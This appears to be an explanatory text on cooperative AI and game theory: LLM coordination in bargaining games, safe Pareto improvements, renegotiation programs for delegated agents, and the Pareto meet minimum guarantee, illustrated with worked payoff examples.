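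Later models vary in how well they coordinate, but a high coordination rate does not show that they divide the payoffs fairly. In *FAIRGAME*, a 2025 framework for testing AI agents with games, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent for 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These rates combine six games, two of them versions of the battle of the sexes, and a match counts the same whether the players took turns or one of them always gave in.

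Even models that alternate between actions may not be taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models play ten rounds of Snowdrift, a game like Chicken. If one player yields and the other insists, the one who yields gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both yield, each gets 3, and if both insist, each gets nothing. Without communication, both copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 games. In 88 per cent of those 583 games, both yielded in one round and both insisted in the next, averaging 1.5 each per round. If one copy had started with the other action, each would have averaged 3.

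## Limiting the loss when conventions differ

When two programs follow different conventions about turns, fairness or random numbers, the firms can end up with nothing. Programmers can prepare for this by specifying what each program should do if the two would otherwise choose different standards. The idea comes from work on people who delegate a decision to representatives without knowing how those representatives will decide.

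### Improvements that need no prediction

Suppose somebody offers to settle the two firms' battle of the sexes with a fair coin flip, worth 2.5 to each on average. Firm 1 may refuse because it expects firm 2 to give way, which would leave firm 1 with 3, and firm 2 may refuse for the same reason. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives a similar example, in which you decide whether two people play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play Chicken.

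Both firms can accept a change more easily if it leaves alone the outcomes they are hoping for and replaces only the bad ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the representatives play. In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each sends an army either to demand it or only to defend its own border:

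| | Country 2: Demand | Country 2: Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1: Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either country could leave its army at home and send only its leader, but an armed country would then invade it, so both send armies. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission and has no idea what the commission will choose. The parliaments can still tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it gave each side −3, with each instruction applying only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

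This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels. The battle of the sexes has no harmless copies of A and B to use this way. For such cases, the journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* lets the players replace a bad outcome with a lottery over better ones. The firms' programs would choose between A and B as if a mismatch gave them nothing, and a shared coin would pick the standard if they mismatched. If their choices followed the mixed equilibrium, this would raise each firm's expected payoff from 1.2 to 2.5. Human representatives would need one round to choose and another to act on the result, but programs that read each other's code can work out the result of the first round without playing it.

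### Best replies to mistaken beliefs

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, the players can coordinate the instructions they give their representatives, but cannot or will not assign probabilities to what those representatives will do. The two firms' programmers, by contrast, have to write their programs separately, and each may have a definite opinion about what the other will write. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether programmers in this position would each choose to include a safeguard.

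They use subjective equilibrium, in which each player has a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the other might submit, and submits a program that maximises their expected payoff given that belief. The belief need not be correct, so subjective equilibrium allows miscoordination, which a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium rules out.

In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers, who meet only if the assistants pick the same slot:

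| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1's author thinks player 2 will probably submit a program that plays Slot 1 against the text "always Slot 1" and Slot 2 against any other text. This is a sensible program to expect because, like Opportunist, it gives way only to an insister. Against it, "always Slot 1" gets 3 and every other text gets at most 1. If the only other possibility is "always Slot 2", against which player 1 can get at most 1, "always Slot 1" is the best choice whenever the author gives the conditional program a probability above 1/3.

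Player 2's author reasons the same way and submits "always Slot 2". The assistants pick different slots and both employers get 0, although each author chose well given what they believed. Either program could have read the other's code, but each author had decided reading it was not worthwhile.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is to put a second layer around whatever program an author was going to submit. They call the original program the default and the result a renegotiation program. It works like this:

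```
1  IF the other program is not a renegotiation program THEN play the default's reply to it; STOP
2  Work out what the two defaults would play against each other
3  Look up the replacement that each program names for that outcome
4  IF the replacements are the same THEN play this player's part in it; STOP
5  Play this player's part in the default outcome
```

A replacement must be at least as good for both employers as the outcome it replaces. If the defaults would both pick Slot 1 or both pick Slot 2, any change that helps one employer hurts the other, so the programs keep that outcome. If the defaults would pick different slots, both programs might choose Slot 3 instead, which gives each employer 1 rather than 0.

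An author cannot lose by letting their program renegotiate, provided that other programs do not treat it worse than they would have treated its default. For example, player 1's author might add the extra layer to "always Slot 1". If the other program does not renegotiate, player 1's program still plays Slot 1. If the other program renegotiates but names a different replacement, both programs play what their defaults would have played. If both name the same replacement, player 1 does at least as well as before.

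Line 4 is the weak point. Suppose the two firms submit renegotiation programs for the battle of the sexes and their defaults clash. Firm 1's program specifies a lottery that picks A 60 per cent of the time, worth 2.6 to firm 1 and 2.4 to firm 2. Firm 2's program specifies a fair coin. Because these differ, both programs return to their defaults and both firms get 0, even though the choice between the lotteries changes each firm's expected payoff by only 0.1. The players have to coordinate on one safe Pareto improvement (SPI) out of many, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem.

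### Accepting a set of outcomes

Programs can avoid much of this loss if each one specifies a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule shared by both programs, called a selection function, picks an outcome from the overlap. It must never pick an outcome if another in the overlap is at least as good for both players and better for one. If the sets do not overlap, the programs return to their defaults.

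The figures in this example are new calculations. Suppose firm 1's program accepts any outcome that gives firm 2 at most 2.4, and firm 2's program accepts any outcome that gives firm 1 at most 2.5. Neither program accepts the other firm's preferred lottery, but both accept an outcome worth 2.5 to firm 1 and 2.4 to firm 2. They can produce it with a shared lottery that picks A with probability 54 per cent and B with probability 44 per cent, and has them deliberately mismatch in the remaining 2 per cent. Each firm then gets exactly what the other firm's preferred lottery would have given it.

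The same method helps in the unequal game, where the firms got 1.17 and 0.58 when one followed Nash's solution and the other equalised payoffs. If each program accepts any outcome that gives the other firm no more than the program's own fairness rule would, the firms get 1.75 and 1.17. The programs still mismatch a quarter of the time, down from 7/12.

A fixed set can still be too rigid. Suppose firm 1's program accepts only outcomes that give firm 2 at most 1.6, and its author considers adding an outcome worth 2 to each firm. If firm 2's program would accept nothing else, the addition raises firm 1's payoff from 0 to 2. But if firm 2's program would also accept an outcome worth 2.4 to firm 1 and 1.6 to firm 2, the addition could lower firm 1's payoff from 2.4 to 2, because neither outcome is better for both firms and the selection function might pick the new one. DiGiovanni and colleagues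 therefore propose conditional set-valued renegotiation, in which a program's set can depend on the rule by which the other program forms its own set. Firm 1's program can then add the outcome only when that helps firm 1.

### The guaranteed minimum

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is at least as good for both players and better for one. The Pareto meet minimum gives each player the lowest payoff that they get in any efficient outcome. With E as the set of efficient outcomes, it is

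m₁ = min u₁(a) and m₂ = min u₂(a), over all a in E.

In the Scheduling Game, each player's minimum, meaning its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, is 1, and both players can get this by meeting at Slot 3. In the battle of the sexes, the efficient outcomes are both firms at A, both at B, and every lottery between the two. Each firm's minimum is therefore 2, which is also what it gets by giving way completely.

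DiGiovanni and colleagues take the term from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied games in which the players talk beforehand. He showed that these players get at least this minimum if they know each other's strategies, apart from any randomisation. DiGiovanni and colleagues want a similar guarantee for authors whose beliefs about each other may be wrong.

To obtain it, each author extends their program's sets. Let x be the outcome the programs would have reached without this extension. Firm 1's program also accepts every outcome that gives firm 2 exactly the larger of m₂ and firm 2's payoff at x, and gives firm 1 at least the larger of m₁ and firm 1's payoff at x. Firm 2's program does the same with the roles reversed. If x is a mismatch in the battle of the sexes, firm 1's program adds the outcomes that give firm 2 exactly 2 and firm 1 between 2 and 3. Firm 2's program adds those that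 give firm 1 exactly 2 and firm 2 between 2 and 3. These additions have one outcome in common, which gives each firm 2.

The theorem concerns any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. If both authors extend their programs in this way and keep the same beliefs, the extended programs also form a subjective equilibrium, and both players now get at least the minimum. The theorem rests on these conditions:

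- The authors submit their programs independently.
- The players can reach intermediate payoffs, through continuous actions or shared lotteries.
- Programs that never renegotiate treat a renegotiating program as they would treat its default.
- Each author is certain that the other program will not respond to the extension by withdrawing any outcome it would otherwise have accepted.
- If the programs add outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the selection function would have picked, the function's new choice is also at least as good for both.

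The proof compares how the extended and original programs do against each program that the author thinks possible. If firm 2's program accepts none of the outcomes that firm 1's program adds, nothing changes. If it accepts some of them and the sets already overlapped, the condition on the selection function ensures that neither firm does worse. If it accepts some and the sets did not overlap before, the new outcome is an added one, and every added outcome is at least as good for both firms as x. Extending the program therefore never lowers firm 1's payoff, and the same holds for firm 2. When both programs are extended, their sets always share the outcome that gives each firm the larger of its minimum and its payoff at x, so neither firm can get less than its minimum.

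More rounds of renegotiation do not ensure a better result. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that repeat the procedure any fixed number of times and must make some improvement in every round. They prove that in games where the players cannot both get their best payoff, some subjective equilibria end as close to the minimum as you like. In the battle of the sexes, for instance, each author may believe the other's program will make larger and larger concessions until it offers almost 3. Each author then does best to write a program that concedes very little in every round. If both do this, the firms can end with barely more than 2 each.

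### What the guarantee is worth in the two games

The guarantee gives the two firms 2 each, compared with 0 from a mismatch and 2.5 from a fair lottery, so it recovers four fifths of what they would lose from a mismatch. A shared lottery produces exactly 2 each if it has both programs choose A 40 per cent of the time, both choose B 40 per cent of the time, and mismatch the remaining 20 per cent.

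This deliberate waste is meant to discourage authors from refusing to give way. An author whose program faces an insister gets 2 by giving way, but would get 2.5 by refusing if a clash led to a fair coin. Firm 1's author, hoping that firm 2 will concede, therefore has a reason not to offer firm 2 more than 2 after a clash. Both authors can still choose to accept better outcomes, and if both accept the fair coin, a suitable selection function can pick it.

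In the pure coordination game, every efficient outcome gives each player a payoff of 1, so the guarantee is the full payoff. After a mismatch, both extended programs accept Left, Right and every lottery between them, and the selection function picks one. If the programs used different selection functions, one could pick Left and the other Right. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a selection function is itself a pure coordination problem, and compare it to choosing a programming language for programs that compare texts. In this game, the theorem therefore assumes the kind of agreement that the players lacked.

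DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the programs' authors have no reason to disagree about the selection function in the battle of the sexes. Suppose one function favours firm 1 and another favours firm 2. Whatever outcome the programs' authors would have reached under one function, they can also reach under the other by having both programs accept only that outcome. Each author should therefore expect to do equally well under either function. DiGiovanni and colleagues get from indifference to agreement by imagining that one player proposes a function and the others accept it in turn. The two firms' authors can't exchange proposals this way, so they still need a published standard or a focal point.

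### Testing the assumptions

The programs have to recognise each other's format, which is less demanding than matching a whole text because the defaults and the sets can differ. If they fail, the loss is smaller than between rival cliques that insist against outsiders, because renegotiation programs return to their defaults. But if two authors invent different formats, neither format protects them. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

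Shared lotteries are essential in the battle of the sexes. If the programs could produce only definite actions, then after a mismatch firm 1's program would add "both at A" and firm 2's would add "both at B". These do not overlap, so both firms would still get 0. The Scheduling Game does not have this problem because Slot 3 already gives each player the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider it harmless in practice to assume that shared lotteries are available, since other work shows how programs can randomise together. The people writing the programs would still have to choose the same method.

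The theorem shows only that an author does no worse by extending a program. An indifferent author might not bother, and both firms would then stay at 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that authors would plausibly prefer more chances to coordinate, other things being equal. In the battle of the sexes, firm 1's author can have a reason to extend the program even without that preference. The extension strictly raises firm 1's expected payoff if the author thinks there is any chance that the defaults will clash and that firm 2's program will accept 2 each.

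Although authors prefer larger sets, they have a reason not to accept every outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that it is risky to accept outcomes that give the other player more than the extension does, because the other author could respond by refusing the outcomes that the first author likes best.

The most doubtful condition is that nobody punishes the extension. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other player has no reason to respond harshly, because the extension adds nothing that is both better for that player and worse for the one who makes it. DiGiovanni qualified this defence in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, saying that the algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fall-back outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

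In the battle of the sexes, a safety net makes tough bargaining attractive in many more cases. Suppose firm 2's author can accept a fair coin, worth 2.5, or hold out for B and get 3 with probability h. If a failed attempt leaves firm 2 with 0, holding out is better only when 3h > 2.5, so h must be above 5/6. If a failed attempt leaves it with 2, holding out is worth 3h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + h, which is more than 2.5 whenever h is above 1/2.

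DiGiovanni suggests offering the fall-back only to a program that does not bargain harder because of the offer. To check this, a program would have to work out from the other's source code what the other would have done without the offer. According to the agenda, this repair looks straightforward but still needs a formal check. Programs' authors may also respond to crude signs, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and demand more from every program that does. The agenda also reports unpublished work in which the main argument did not seem to need simultaneous submission, though this too needs checking.

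### Keeping a reason to give way

A safe Pareto improvement compares each pair of defaults with the same pair after the change. But authors who know about the safety net may write different defaults. Take the earlier choice between Insist and Follow, where two Followers share a fair lottery, and suppose that a clash between two insisters now pays 2 each:

| | Firm 2: Insist | Firm 2: Follow |
|---|---|---|
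| **Firm 1: Insist** | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Firm 1: Follow** | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Without the safety net, each author insisted with probability 0.2 and had an expected payoff of 2.4. If they kept insisting at that rate, the safety net would raise their expected payoff to 2.48. But Insist now does as well as Follow against an insister and better against a Follower. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both authors always insist and each gets 2, which is less than the 2.4 they expected without the safety net. The safety net does help if two Followers always mismatch, because it then raises the expected payoff from 1.2 to 2.

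DiGiovanni compares this effect to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and distinguishes two conditions that might rule it out. Participation independence requires a player to make the same demands as if the other player had refused to take part in the improvement. Authors who submit simultaneously meet this condition because neither can react to the other's choice. Foreknowledge independence requires a player to make the same demands they would have made if they had known in advance that the other would refuse. Authors who insist on their demands only because they expect the improvement to limit their losses violate this condition. Researchers have not settled whether players should require this stronger condition before they take part.

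Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid the effect by using a stricter requirement for what counts as an improvement. They study token games, in which players commit to acting on the result of a game and then play it by choosing between symbols. The token game must have the same strategic structure as the original, so each player's payoffs can change only by a positive multiplier and a fixed amount. A player who would have given way in the original game therefore has the same reason to give way in the token game.

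Their theorems imply that the battle of the sexes has no improvement of this kind, even if the players can destroy some of their payoff or pay each other. Meeting at A or at B already produces the largest possible total, 5, so neither player can gain there unless the other loses. Firm 1's payoffs of 3 and 2 must therefore stay the same. If multiplying by one number and adding another leaves both 3 and 2 unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, so the payoff from a mismatch must still be 0.

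The firms can get round this by involving an outsider. Suppose they agree always to connect using A, which earns them 5 in total, and to divide the money according to a token game. If their tokens match, they divide the 5 so that each gets its payoff from the battle of the sexes. If their tokens differ, they pay all 5 to the holder of a security that they sold beforehand, splitting the price equally. Each firm then gets its usual payoff plus half the price, so its incentives are unchanged.

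If a buyer expects the firms to play the mixed equilibrium, the tokens will differ with probability 13/25 and the security is worth 2.6. If the buyer pays that price, each firm expects 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5, the same as from a fair coin. Firm 1 can accept the sale even if it is sure that firm 2 will give way, because it then expects 3 plus half the price. The firms must make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer must have no influence over their choices, and the price must stay hidden until they have played. If no outsider will estimate the odds, two pairs of firms can exchange securities instead.

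All of this requires payoffs that the firms can transfer and a binding agreement before they play. The firms may also have several improvements to choose from. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated two-player games, payments made safe improvements much more common. But payments also tended to make it harder to bargain over which improvement to use, because they let one player gain at the other's expense.
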